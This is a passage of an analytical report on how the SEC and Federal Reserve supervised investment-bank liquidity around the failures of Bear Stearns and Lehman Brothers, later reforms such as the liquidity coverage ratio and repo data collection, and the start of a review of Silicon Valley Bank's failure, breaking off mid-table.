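In effect, the SEC assumed that *r* was 100 percent for good collateral. If that were true, departing lenders would do no harm. The pool is also large enough if lenders only demand worse terms. With a 5 percent haircut, $75 billion of loans requires about $79 billion of collateral, and the haircut would have to rise to almost 28 percent before the firm needed to find $18 billion. Bear Stearns was therefore well prepared for the trouble the SEC had planned for, but not for lenders who refused to lend at all.

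Part of the problem would have arisen even if lenders had kept accepting good collateral, because Bear Stearns also used repo to finance securities that were hard to sell. According to *March 2008*, mortgage-related securities often backed its borrowing. Some of these had no reliable market price, and together those were worth more than the firm's equity. If such securities had backed a quarter of the overnight borrowing, lenders would have emptied the firm's liquidity pool by refusing them, even if every lender still took Treasuries. The SEC could have asked how much of the repo depended on weak collateral while still assuming that lenders would accept good collateral.

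The test also rewarded a change that made the firm more exposed to a run. Bear Stearns had been replacing unsecured borrowing with repo since late 2006. Chan's figures show how much this helped it on paper:

| | End of 2006 ($ billion) | First quarter of 2008 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term unsecured debt, counted in the test | 29.1 | 8.5 |
| Repo, not counted in the test | 69.7 | 98.3 |
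| Total | 98.8 | 106.8 |

The total grew by $8 billion, while the part the test counted fell by about 70 percent. The firm's score could improve even if the amount it might have to repay at short notice did not fall.

The auditors also criticized the test's one-year horizon, since a real crisis unfolds much faster. The division reasonably replied that more unsecured debt comes due in a year than in two months, so the longer horizon requires a larger pool. If the SEC had shortened the horizon and still left out repo, the test would have been easier to pass.

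Kyle saw that the assumption about secured lending depended on access to a central bank. If a firm can always take its collateral to a central bank, a supervisor can reasonably expect someone to lend against it. A firm without that access has reason to arrange committed loans in advance. Investment banks had no such access before March 2008, yet the SEC assumed a certainty of funding that only a central bank could provide.

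### How fast the lenders left

Good data on the run are scarce. Copeland and colleagues had no data for March 2008, but found sudden withdrawals in the tri-party market later that year. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick, whose work Chan summarizes, describe a different kind of run, in which lenders raise haircuts and stop accepting some types of collateral. This kind of run leaves a firm some time to respond, whereas a large lender that withdraws outright can take back billions of dollars overnight.

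Chan pieced together the last week from Cohan's book and newspaper reports. On Monday, Rabobank refused to renew a $500 million loan due later that week, and on Tuesday ING withdrew another $500 million. By Wednesday, the firm's largest repo counterparties were asking for more collateral and believed it owed them an extra $1.5 billion. Two fund managers then refused to continue their daily lending, which had been $6 billion from Fidelity and $4.5 billion from Federated Investors. Their combined $10.5 billion was about 14 percent of the firm's overnight borrowing but 58 percent of Monday's liquidity pool.

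By Chan's account, lenders had pulled $20 billion of the $75 billion by the end of Wednesday. That is about 27 percent, and losing 24 percent would have emptied an $18 billion pool if the firm could not reuse any of the collateral. But the SEC's figures show $12.4 billion still in the pool that evening and a fall of $10.4 billion on Thursday. Bear Stearns may have found other lenders for some of the collateral, or some of the withdrawals may have taken effect only on Thursday. The $20 billion figure may also be wrong, because Chan got it second-hand. Still, by all of these accounts the serious damage took about two days, so a weekly report could have missed it completely.

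Chan found that the firm's reliance on repo, relative to total assets, was slightly higher in 2002 than in early 2008, and nothing had gone wrong in 2002. By 2008 the condition of the market had changed, and the quality of the collateral probably had too. Mortgage and asset-backed securities had become a larger part of the firm's holdings by 2006 and 2007, while Treasury and agency debt had shrunk. A supervisor who looked only at the amount of repo would have missed this change.

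### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The best evidence against Cox's explanation comes from Bear Stearns itself. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that, more than a year before the collapse, the firm had developed a 60-day analysis of the cash it would receive and pay out in a crisis. Unlike the SEC's test, this analysis did not assume that secured funding would always be available. In November 2006, the firm began seeking committed secured credit lines, which lenders would have to honor in bad times. The auditors concluded that a crisis like the one in March 2008 was "not totally unanticipated."

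Cox's statement may still be true, because he was speaking about regulators' models. But the SEC still had a responsibility to ask why a firm it supervised was using a stricter assumption than the SEC's. The auditors' account of the firm's planning draws on material that the SEC held, and the division's reply shows that it knew about the 60-day analysis. The division described the analysis as a different measure for a more acute event, and what happened to Bear Stearns can fairly be described as such an event.

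The 60-day analysis was not a clear prediction, however. It assumed that the firm could draw on its credit lines, including some that lenders had not committed to honor. Bear Stearns planned to correct this and to extend the analysis to a year. The published audit does not give the results, so it is unclear whether the firm passed its own test. The forecasts may also have been unreliable, since the firm's treasury staff told SEC inspectors in March 2008 that they were still developing a system that could accurately predict the next day's cash needs.

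Bear Stearns was also relying more on repo while it made these plans. Its 2007 annual report described secured funding as "inherently less credit sensitive and thus more stable." The firm had evidently considered that repo lenders might stop lending, but still trusted them more than its unsecured lenders. The division cited the same view in its own defense.

The SEC might have had a more direct warning. Some repo lenders had agreed to "evergreen" loans, which they could end only after a notice period. Notice on a six-month evergreen loan gave the borrower half a year's warning that it would lose the money. The auditors could not determine what the SEC had known about such notices. The division replied that Bear Stearns had kept its staff informed of significant losses of evergreen loans, but that these losses should not be treated as a sign of a coming run on Bear Stearns because such loans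 were becoming scarcer for most investment banks in 2007. But if secured lenders were shortening their commitments across the industry, the SEC had even more reason to doubt a test that assumed they would stay.

The division's best argument was that a large enough pool would have cost too much. To survive the loss of all $75 billion without reusing any collateral, Bear Stearns would have needed another $57 billion in its pool. It had recently issued a ten-year bond at 3.62 percentage points above the Treasury rate. Borrowing the $57 billion at that spread and keeping it in Treasuries would have cost about $2.1 billion a year, roughly 17 percent of its equity. No investment bank could have done this for long without changing its business model.

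But the SEC could have required Bear Stearns to be able to survive a partial loss of repo, such as the loss of its two or three largest lenders or of all loans against mortgage securities. If the firm could not, the SEC could have made it borrow for longer or hold fewer of those securities. SEC staff began working on scenarios with a substantial loss of secured funding after Bear Stearns collapsed, but the firm's own analysis suggests that they could have started in 2006.

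### What the Fed would have seen on March 7

On Friday, March 7, the main figures, the pool and the capital ratio, were well above the program's thresholds. *March 2008* reports that SEC staff who inspected the pool in early March found "no significant issues." The pool fell by $3 billion on March 7, but it had doubled within a week in early February, so a Fed official who saw the whole series would have had little reason to single out that drop.

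The figures alone might not have alarmed the Fed. By Wednesday of the following week it had the SEC's much lower numbers, but it sent examiners only on Thursday night.

The SEC received details of Bear Stearns's repo borrowing, but the Fed might have reacted to them differently. A central bank that expected to lend would have wanted to know how much the firm had to renew each morning, which lenders supplied it and what collateral they held. With the figures used here, the pool covered less than a quarter of the overnight borrowing. Fed staff who understood the morning unwind would probably have found that more worrying than the SEC did. They might also have found similar ratios at other investment banks, which would have made it harder to see that Bear Stearns would fail first.

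Even if the Fed had not expected a run, with a week's notice its examiners could have started valuing the firm's mortgage securities on March 7, instead of seeing them for the first time the night before the loan.

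## What happened once the Fed had access

The New York Fed had one night to examine Bear Stearns and six months to examine Lehman Brothers. Its staff arrived at Lehman on March 17, 2008, the Monday after the rescue, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. During those months, senior officials at the Fed, the SEC and the Treasury all thought Lehman could be the next investment bank to fail. If missing data had been the main problem in March, the officials should have done much better with Lehman.

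This period is an imperfect test of the rival explanations because the Fed was by then lending to investment banks, everyone had seen repo lenders run, and Lehman had property losses that better information could not undo. But the evidence is unusually good, because the bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Anton Valukas, who interviewed the officials and read many of their emails. His *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) covers what each agency knew about Lehman's cash and when.

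### Teams inside the four firms

The New York Fed and the SEC sent teams to Lehman, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and the Treasury sent people as well. According to *March to August 2008*, the Fed wanted to know whether each firm had enough cash to meet its commitments and enough capital to cover its probable losses.

The New York Fed was there as a lender, and Geithner described it to Valukas as a "rather late, reluctant creditor." A chronology by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) lists seven days in March and April on which Lehman borrowed from the Fed's overnight facility, never more than $2.3 billion at a time. Lehman did not borrow from it again until the day it filed for bankruptcy.

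Lehman sent both agencies the same daily summary of its liquidity. The New York Fed's analysts also questioned the firm's treasurer, Paolo Tonucci, and wrote a daily report for their colleagues on the liquidity pool, the firm's borrowing, its clearing banks and the rumors about it. *Lehman IB Update* (2008), their report for September 12, records that the pool had fallen from $37.6 billion to $34 billion in a day. Tonucci attributed most of the fall to $1.6 billion of loan funding, $1.3 billion for the British broker-dealer, which was losing customers, and $800 million for derivatives.

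The Fed's own staff could now explain a one-day change in Lehman's pool by the next morning. They needed no new legal right to do this, at least while Lehman wanted to stay on good terms with its lender of last resort. But the Fed still had no power to make Lehman act on what the staff found.

### A test that included repo

The SEC's old liquidity standard did not count repo as cash a firm might lose. Less than two months after Bear Stearns failed, regulators had produced a test that did. Valukas says the SEC left the design to the New York Fed, while the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes a joint effort that also involved the firms. In May, New York Fed staff calculated that Lehman would run $84 billion short of cash in the test's "Bear Stearns" scenario and $15 billion short in its other scenario, "Bear Stearns Light."

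In a presentation covering April to November 2008, Lehman Brothers considered losing all its funding at once and concluded that it would never run out of cash, because it expected to pledge its assets the same day to the Fed and, through its German bank, to the European Central Bank. It also called the scenario "too simplistic and unrealistic." As a lender of last resort, the Fed wanted to know how much it might have to lend, so an analysis that already counted on the Fed's loans was almost useless to it.

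In the next exercise, the SEC and New York Fed asked each firm to prepare a severe scenario, though milder than the Bear Stearns one, without relying on the Fed's new facilities (*Joint Request from SEC and FRBNY*, May 20, 2008). The firms had to project cash flows for the parent company and its main subsidiaries, daily for two weeks and then weekly for two more. They could choose nearly all the other assumptions.

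New York Fed staff then ran a version with mostly uniform assumptions, dated June 25. The New York Fed's *Primary Dealer Monitoring* (2008) lists how much of each kind of funding a firm would lose within four weeks:

| Source of funding | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Unsecured borrowing that falls due | 100 percent |
| Repo against Treasuries, agency debt and agency mortgage securities | None |
| Repo against other liquid bonds, or liquid shares | 20 percent |
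| Repo against less liquid bonds or shares | 50 percent |
| Repo against illiquid bonds | 100 percent |
| Cash that brokerage customers can withdraw | 50 percent |

The firm in the earlier examples has $19 billion of repo and $1 billion of cash. Suppose $10 billion of the repo is against Treasuries, $5 billion against liquid bonds, $2 billion against less liquid bonds and $2 billion against illiquid ones. Under the June assumptions, the firm loses no funding against the Treasuries, $1 billion against the liquid bonds, $1 billion against the less liquid bonds and $2 billion against the illiquid ones. It needs $4 billion for its repo alone, four times its cash, whereas the SEC's old standard required nothing for the same repo.

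Even the June test was milder than the run on Bear Stearns in one respect. It assumed that lenders would always accept Treasuries, but Bear Stearns's treasurer said some of his lenders had refused them by the last Thursday.

Lehman still failed it:

| Lehman's June result | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Unsecured borrowing not renewed | 14 |
| Secured borrowing not renewed | 32 |
| Loan commitments and similar obligations | 8 |
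| Customer withdrawals, collateral calls and derivatives | 13 |
| Total needed (after rounding) | 66 |
| Cash available | 51 |
| Shortfall | 15 |

New York Fed staff blamed Lehman's overnight commercial paper and its use of overnight repo to finance hard-to-sell assets. They recommended that Lehman improve its position by $15 billion. They also noted that its possible loss of secured funding, $32 billion, equaled 62 percent of the $51 billion in cash available. As a point for discussion, they calculated that Lehman would have to reduce this loss by about another $15 billion to bring it down to a third of the cash. Lehman could also lower the ratio by adding cash, while borrowing for longer or selling the assets would reduce the loss itself.

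The test found that Lehman and Merrill Lynch each had 78 percent of the cash they would need, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were relatively sound. Fed staff complained that Merrill did not acknowledge how small its pool of cash was. Less than three months later, Lehman was bankrupt and Merrill had agreed to sell itself. The test had identified the two weakest firms, which supports the view that regulators had been watching the wrong measure before March. But having a better measure by the end of June did not prevent Lehman's failure.

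### How Lehman passed

Lehman Brothers ran its own tests on similar assumptions, and the table draws on a summary by the firm. Lehman used "mitigants" to mean anything it expected to offset the loss of secured funding. The row for other outflows shows what remains after subtracting the listed items.

| $ billion | May 20 | June 25 | July 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 44.4 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
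| Secured funding lost | −45.1 | −40.7 | −32.5 |
| Mitigants | +11.1 | +17.5 | +14.3 |
| Other outflows | −16.4 | −14.9 | −10.6 |
| Cash at the end | −6.0 | 13.1 | 11.9 |

Some of the improvement after May was probably real. Lehman raised $6 billion of capital in June and was trying to sell illiquid assets and borrow for longer. But it passed in June and July only because of the mitigants. Without them, it would have ended $4.4 billion short in June and $2.4 billion in July.

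Lehman's June result was $28 billion better than the New York Fed's, although both calculations began with about $51 billion of cash. Lehman assumed a net loss of $23 billion in secured funding, while the Fed assumed $32 billion. Lehman also counted only $3 billion of unsecured debt to repay, compared with the Fed's $14 billion. These two items explain about $20 billion of the gap. The Fed's data were a few weeks older, so Lehman may have reduced its short-term debt in the meantime. Either way, the regulators had both results and good reason to ask why they differed so much.

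Valukas found no sign that any agency required Lehman to act on the results. The SEC ran the program Lehman had joined, so it had the best claim to do so. Its staff had read a draft of the inspector general's criticism of how they had supervised Bear Stearns. Valukas asked Matthew Eichner, the SEC official responsible for Lehman, whether the staff had changed their approach in response. "We were tied to the mast here," Eichner replied, adding that they had few opportunities to re-engineer anything.

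Christopher Cox defended the SEC on different grounds. "There's no amount of liquidity that can protect you from an indefinite run," he told Valukas. This is true, but the June test covered only a partial loss of funding over four weeks, and Lehman still failed it.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw Lehman's savings bank, also held back, as the SEC had. It concluded in July that Lehman had made an "outsized bet" on commercial real estate and had broken its own risk limits. It thought that selling much of this property might be key to Lehman's survival as an independent firm. Valukas could not tell whether anyone had ordered Lehman to address these problems.

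By the summer, selling assets quickly was also dangerous. Geithner told Valukas that a sale could look like weakness and reveal that a firm had overvalued what it still held. The agencies persuaded the firms to become somewhat safer, and all four raised capital or reduced their overnight repo. But Lehman's regulators relied on persuasion even after the firm had failed three of their tests.

### Sharing the figures but not the analysis

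The two agencies had equal access to Lehman's data and staff. They often did not tell each other what they made of the data.

The clearest case involves two SEC staff reviews, one comparing the investment banks' liquidity and the other their commercial real estate. The New York Fed knew about both and asked to see them, but the SEC declined. The SEC later explained that the reviews were still drafts when Lehman went bankrupt.

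The New York Fed was lending to these companies, so rough comparisons in August would have been more useful to it than polished ones in October. Still, an agency has reason to be careful with a draft that may contain mistakes about named companies. The refusal also contrasts with earlier years, when the New York Fed brought the SEC into some of its own cross-firm reviews, including one on liquidity risk, according to its *Observations on the Role of Supervision in the Current Financial Crisis* (2008).

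The Fed was cautious too. Cox says in *March to August 2008* that it feared investment banks would stop talking openly if they thought the Fed might refer them to the SEC for enforcement. Fed officials had raised a similar worry about banks in 2007, so Cox was probably not inventing an excuse. But this fear explains little about Lehman's liquidity figures, because Lehman itself was sending them to both agencies.

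New York Fed staff told Valukas, more simply, that they saw no duty to volunteer information to the SEC, which did not always share its own. One of them said "there was not a warm audience" for sharing. Some also thought the SEC's people at Lehman lacked the time or expertise to evaluate the data. Bernanke described the SEC as out of its depth. Cox answered that other agencies, including the Fed and the Treasury, had hired SEC staff away, which they were unlikely to have done if those people were incompetent.

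### The memorandum of July 7

Ten weeks before Lehman failed, Bernanke and Cox signed a general agreement to share information. They had become personally involved in the negotiations because of issues Bernanke called "tricky," such as whether the SEC could use the Fed's information to start an investigation. In the Federal Reserve's press release (2008), Bernanke said the agreement "formalizes and strengthens" existing cooperation, and Cox called it "smart government."

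The SEC and Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers many subjects, including money laundering and the rules for banks that act as brokers. These are the main terms for investment banks:

| Subject | What the agencies agreed |
|---|---|
| Information and analysis on the firms' finances, including liquidity and funding | Each provides it "on an ongoing basis to the extent requested" |
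| Meetings | They try to meet at least quarterly |
| Warnings | Each tries to tell the other about issues that may affect the other's work, in advance if feasible |
| Liquidity standards | They work together to set expectations, explain them to the firms and monitor compliance |
| Legal force | The agreement is not binding, and neither agency has to create or keep any information |

The phrase "to the extent requested" was a serious weakness, because an agency has to know that something exists before it can ask for it. Even when the New York Fed knew about the SEC's two cross-firm reviews and asked for them, it did not get them. It could not compel the SEC to share them because the agreement created no enforceable rights.

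The clause on warnings could have made up for this, because it did not depend on a request, and an important discovery about a firm's cash would surely have counted as an issue affecting the other agency's work. But it required each agency only to "endeavor" to pass such things on. The New York Fed staff who told Valukas that they had no duty to volunteer information were legally right, though they were not following the spirit of what Bernanke had signed.

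The quarterly meetings were also too infrequent for a crisis. Lehman failed before the first quarter under the agreement was over. The agreement required staff to discuss exchanging particular reports more often, and they could agree to do so.

The enforcement terms were a compromise. The SEC needed the Fed's written consent to use the Fed's own analysis or opinions in an investigation. It could use, without consent, data that the Fed had obtained from a firm the SEC supervised, but it needed consent to disclose those data to outsiders. Both agencies said they would normally deal with problems through supervision and turn to enforcement only if that failed. The Fed therefore had little reason to withhold its own conclusions from the SEC, but a cautious treasurer at Lehman could still worry that a figure given to a Fed analyst might reach SEC investigators.

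Congress was uneasy about the agreement for a different reason. As Hamilton recounts in *Key Senators Assert Oversight of SEC-FED MOU on Investment Banks*, Christopher Dodd and Richard Shelby, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Cox and Bernanke telling them not to carry out the agreement until the committee could decide whether it was in the public interest. The senators pointed out that Congress had not authorized permanent Fed lending to investment banks, or the SEC's program for groups that owned banks, and they did not want two agencies to settle those questions by private agreement.

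Dodd also hoped the agreement would improve regulation, and acknowledged that it gave neither agency any new power. This makes the objection look somewhat excessive, because the agencies were only promising to exchange information they already had. But the senators were right that the arrangement depended on a voluntary program and emergency loans, and could end if either did.

Valukas's evidence on Lehman's liquidity pool contradicts the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's conclusion that the agreement had fixed the lack of communication between the agencies.

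### What the agencies knew about Lehman's pool

After Bear Stearns failed, the clearing banks became more worried about the money they lent investment banks during the day. For the first time, JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon began to demand collateral worth more than these loans. Lehman met such demands partly with assets from its liquidity pool. This encumbered the assets, meaning that a creditor had a claim on them, but Lehman continued to report them as part of the pool.

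The contracts helped Lehman justify this. Andrew Yeung, one of its lawyers, recalled an instruction to limit JPMorgan's claim to the daytime in an August agreement, which would let Lehman describe the collateral as free overnight. But if Lehman had kept the collateral, JPMorgan could have stopped clearing its trades the next morning. A September agreement let Lehman recover collateral on three days' written notice. That met Lehman's own rule, which allowed five days to turn an asset in the pool into cash, but the SEC's standard was usually 24 hours. Eichner recalled that the SEC had told Lehman about this standard, but Valukas found no evidence that the SEC had directed the firm to comply.

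The agencies discovered the encumbered assets separately:

| Date in 2008 | Agency | What it learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | SEC | The pool includes a $2 billion deposit that Citigroup wanted as a condition of doing business | Subtracts it in its own calculations |
| August 20 | New York Fed | The pool includes $5 billion posted to JPMorgan and $2 billion to Citigroup | Subtracts $7 billion in its own calculations; apparently does not make sure the SEC knows |
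| Late August | SEC | JPMorgan wants $5 billion of collateral | Asks Lehman, whose treasurer says this will "not affect" the pool |
| September 12 | SEC | About $25 billion of the pool is tied up at clearing banks | An analyst emails the New York Fed |

News of the August 20 discovery reached Geithner and other senior officials at the New York Fed. One of them, Arthur Angulo, could see an argument for counting the $7 billion if the clearing banks released it every night, but said it "doesn't seem quite right" to call it unencumbered. His colleague Jan Voigts agreed. Taking $7 billion out of the cash in the June test would have increased Lehman's shortfall from $15 billion to $22 billion.

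A few days later, the SEC accepted the treasurer's assurance about the same $5 billion. If the New York Fed had passed on what it knew, SEC staff would have had good reason to challenge him. The SEC also did not know about the agreements of August 26 and September 9, which greatly expanded JPMorgan's power over the collateral.

On September 10, Lehman's finance chief, Ian Lowitt, told investors that the firm's liquidity pool "remains strong at $42 billion," according to CNNMoney (2009). Two days later, the SEC's Michael Hsu wrote to a New York Fed official that the pool was "almost totally locked up with clearing banks," which he called "a really big problem." By his figures, about three-quarters of the remaining $34 billion was unavailable. Frontline's *From Bear to Lehman* (2012) reports that Lehman could quickly turn less than $2 billion of the pool into cash.

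Hsu's email shows that the agencies could share important information quickly. An official at the New York Fed forwarded it to Geithner the same day. But that was a Friday, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the following Monday. The New York Fed had known about part of the problem for more than three weeks.

Frontline cites a Financial Times report that Merrill Lynch warned both agencies in the spring that its competitor Lehman was probably overstating its liquidity. In July, a New York Fed official was still citing Lehman's reported liquidity figure in a discussion about whether the firm could go bankrupt.

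### Why nobody made Lehman correct the figure

The New York Fed and the SEC had both stopped believing Lehman's reported liquidity figure, but neither told the firm to change it. Explaining the New York Fed's position, Voigts told Valukas that "how Lehman reports its liquidity is up to the SEC and the world." Eichner said that the SEC applied a narrower standard than the firms did, but was "very comfortable" with letting them publish the numbers they had worked out with their accountants. Lehman's auditors regarded the contents of the liquidity pool as a "regulatory issue."

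Valukas also found no evidence that the SEC staff who monitored Lehman had brought up its published liquidity figures with the SEC division responsible for company disclosures. The SEC had a similar internal communication problem over Bear Stearns's subprime mortgages.

The SEC had made Lehman change its liquidity pool before. In 2005, it objected to the inclusion of a $1.5 billion bank credit line, which Lehman eventually removed. Around the end of 2007, it asked Lehman to remove some commercial paper, and Lehman did. So a lack of power probably doesn't explain why the SEC didn't act on the Citigroup deposit in June, which SEC staff had raised with the head of their division.

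Eichner and Voigts did not give Valukas the risk of a run as their reason for not correcting the figure in public, although a correction could have started the feared run and an official might reasonably have decided to wait. That risk was also much smaller in June, when the disputed deposit was $2 billion, than in September. The regulators' silence later helped Lehman's executives, because Valukas cited it as one reason for finding too little evidence that any of them had breached their duties in reporting the pool.

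At a House hearing on the findings, Bernanke said that the Fed had not been Lehman's supervisor. According to Courthouse News, he said, "We only had the nuclear option of essentially letting it fail." This is a fair description of the Fed's formal powers. But the Fed had been pressing Lehman for months to raise capital and borrow more safely, and it needed no formal powers to tell the SEC about the $7 billion.

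Mary Schapiro, who had succeeded Cox at the SEC, was more self-critical, calling the program "undermanaged" and saying, "We could have pushed the limits of our authority." Valukas told the committee that the Fed had lacked the authority and the SEC had lacked the skills, and that together they could have solved some of the problems. His own evidence suggests that a lack of skill was only part of the SEC's problem, since its staff had understood in June that the Citigroup deposit did not belong in the pool.

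### What the Fed did with its six months

Access did help the Fed prepare for a failure. In July, its staff drafted a plan to support an investment bank whose clearing bank no longer wanted to lend to it during the day. The Fed would lend to the clearing bank each morning, and the clearing bank would repay the loan if the investment bank survived the day. Staff applied haircuts to the securities Lehman was financing through repo and calculated how much more collateral it would need. They could not have done this for Bear Stearns in March without first getting the details from the firm or JPMorgan.

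Patrick Parkinson of the Fed thought the scheme was unnecessary. The Fed already stood ready to replace the overnight lenders, so he suggested telling JPMorgan that refusing to unwind would be "unforgiveable." A week later, he acknowledged that this might not be enough, because the Fed's overnight facility did not accept much of Lehman's collateral.

Dudley proposed a larger rescue, modeled on Maiden Lane. A new company would take $60 billion of Lehman's hard-to-sell assets, with Lehman covering the first $5 billion of losses and the Fed financing or guaranteeing the other $55 billion. Geithner replied that they needed to think more about which assets to take. The Fed adopted neither plan. Over the weekend of September 12, it tried to get private firms to finance Lehman's bad assets so that Barclays could buy the rest, but the deal fell through.

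Bernanke later said that Lehman did not have enough collateral for a legal loan. Outside experts still argue about this. Valukas noted that a New York Fed planning document from September 10 listed several legal obstacles but raised no concern about the Fed's authority to lend. This case matters for judging the value of information because officials had detailed figures and two draft rescue plans, and still disagreed afterwards about whether a rescue had been possible.

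Fed officials knew much less about who would suffer if Lehman failed. On August 8, Parkinson circulated a plan for assessing Lehman's derivatives. According to Frontline, one official answered that a serious assessment would require Lehman's master agreements, the contracts that set the terms of its trades with each counterparty. Asking for them, the official said, would "be a huge negative signal." Another official doubted that the answers would arrive in time and feared that asking would make matters worse.

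Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, told Frontline that officials had in a sense "to deliberately turn a blind eye." These emails are the best evidence that the Fed sometimes preferred not to look. But the officials feared frightening the market, not becoming responsible for Lehman. That fear was reasonable in August, when a request to Lehman alone would have suggested that the Fed thought the firm was in trouble. In April, with teams already inside all four investment banks, the Fed could have asked every firm for the same documents and attracted much less attention.

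When Lehman failed, officials' forecasts of the damage ranged from a minor disruption to a catastrophe. Bernanke told Valukas that he had expected the damage to be 90 to 95 on a scale of 100, and that it was actually "maybe 140."

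## Later tests: better data after 2010 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

The Fed had daily figures on Lehman Brothers' cash but no power to make the firm act on them. Within a few years, it had that power over the largest surviving investment banks, and much better data. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day. The Fed supervised the bank, received its liquidity data and could lend to it, so its failure helps show how much the Fed's lack of access mattered in 2008.

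### What Congress changed

Most supervision of investment banks moved from the SEC to the Fed before Congress acted, because the firms that escaped bankruptcy had joined or become bank holding companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made this hard to reverse. It abolished the voluntary route to SEC supervision that Congress had created in 1999. It also kept large banking groups that had taken government capital in the crisis under Fed supervision, even if they later gave up their banks. These changes dealt with Cox's complaint that firms could leave supervision whenever they liked.

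The Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that includes the Fed and the SEC. The council can place other financial companies under Fed supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. It did this to four companies, but none was still under that supervision by the end of 2018.

At the same time, Congress narrowed the Fed's emergency lending under Section 13(3):

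- The Fed must lend through a program open to a broad group of firms, and cannot set one up to save a single company from bankruptcy.
- The Treasury secretary must approve the program.
- Insolvent firms cannot borrow.
- The collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.

These terms rule out another loan like the one to Bear Stearns, or another Maiden Lane. They allow a facility for all primary dealers, like the one the Fed opened in March 2020. The limits arguably give the Fed more reason to collect data in advance, because it may have to judge within days which of many applicants are solvent.

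### A report on each large bank's cash

The Fed's main source of liquidity data is now form *FR 2052a*, which covers a firm's assets, funding and possible obligations by product and maturity date. Firms report for the whole group and for each important subsidiary. The Fed can therefore see how much borrowing falls due the next morning and whether the cash to repay it is stuck in a subsidiary. The weekly form that Bear Stearns's securities arm filed in 2008 did not cover the parent company's cash.

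The largest American banking groups file the form every day (Federal Reserve, 2015), and smaller groups file monthly. The Fed's authority to collect the form comes partly from the Dodd-Frank Act, so it no longer needs a firm's goodwill or an invitation from another agency.

### The liquidity coverage ratio

In 2014, American bank regulators also adopted a new minimum standard, the liquidity coverage ratio:

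liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days

A firm under the full rule needs a ratio of at least 100 percent. According to the Federal Register's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio* (2014), the rule first applied mainly to banking groups with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure. Regulators set how much of each type of funding a firm must assume it will lose, so the firm cannot choose its own assumptions as Lehman did. eCFR's *Outflow amounts*, the current text of the rule, sets 3 percent for the most stable household deposits. For repo, the percentage depends mainly on the collateral.

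The table applies the rule to a firm like Bear Stearns, with an $18 billion liquidity pool and $75 billion of overnight repo. The collateral split and the amount of unsecured debt are invented.

| Funding due within 30 days | $ billion | Assumed loss | Outflow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo against Treasuries | 40 | 0 percent | 0 |
| Repo against agency mortgage securities | 15 | 15 percent | 2.25 |
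| Repo against investment-grade corporate bonds | 5 | 50 percent | 2.5 |
| Repo against mortgage securities without government backing | 15 | 100 percent | 15 |
| Unsecured debt | 5 | 100 percent | 5 |
| Total | 80 | | 24.75 |

The ratio is 18 ÷ 24.75, or about 73 percent, so the firm fails. The SEC's standard left out repo and would have counted only the unsecured debt. To pass with the same pool, the firm could finance about $7 billion of its weakest mortgage securities with loans longer than 30 days. The real Bear Stearns would probably have had an even lower ratio, because it kept most of its pool in money market funds, which do not count as high-quality liquid assets under the rule.

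Like the Fed's June 2008 test, the rule assumes that lenders will always accept Treasuries. That assumption is safer now because, since 2021, the Fed has run a standing facility where primary dealers can borrow against Treasuries and agency securities. But a firm with just enough cash to cover the rule's assumed outflows for 30 days could still run out in two days if lenders left faster.

### Seventeen years to measure the repo market

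Regulators took much longer to collect data on the whole repo market. The New York Fed's tri-party data date from 2015, according to FindKnowDo's *OFR Researchers Size U.S. Repo Market at $12.6 Trillion*. Regulators then gained data on repos that go through a central clearing house, which stands between the two sides and guarantees the trades. They still lacked data on repos that two firms arrange directly with each other, without a clearing house. Many hedge funds borrow from dealers this way, which is why the Fed had to survey them about haircuts in March 2008.

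The Dodd-Frank Act gave the job of filling this gap to a new Treasury office, the Office of Financial Research. The Treasury Department's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024) states that the Act requires the office to collect data for the oversight council and provide them to the council's members. This requirement is stronger than the 2008 memorandum, which was not binding.

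The office began with voluntary pilots in 2015 and 2022, each covering a small group of dealers on a few days. It adopted a final rule in May 2024 that required daily reports from firms with large exposures. Securities dealers started reporting that December. Other large financial companies were due to start on April 1, 2025, but the Office of Financial Research (2025) postponed their deadline to June 30.

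The collection was complete in July 2025, more than 17 years after Bear Stearns failed. The Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) could then estimate the market's size from actual transactions for the first time. It found average daily exposures of $12.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, about $700 billion more than earlier estimates. A trade press article, *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*, put the newly covered part at $5 trillion. If regulators had expected half that amount, the total should have risen by much more than $700 billion, so the two comparisons must use different earlier estimates.

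By 2026, the data were in regular use. In March, *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) used them to identify which types of institution were net lenders and which were net borrowers. In August, the Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026) showed that the share of Treasury repo going through a clearing house had fallen from a peak of 53 percent to about 46 percent.

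The tri-party data would have mattered most for Bear Stearns, and the Fed got those data seven years after the rescue. Data on the market in which dealers mostly lend took longer to get.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and it invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The San Francisco Fed had 15 full-time staff supervising the bank in December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. By comparison, the SEC had used about 13 people to monitor five investment banks.

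Fed staff who had not supervised the bank wrote this review in less than seven weeks. In the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), they cautioned that they had the benefit of hindsight. They could read the supervisors' files and interview them, and their account gives a detailed record of the warnings:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank's liquidity stress test and emergency funding plan are weak | Issue six formal findings on liquidity |
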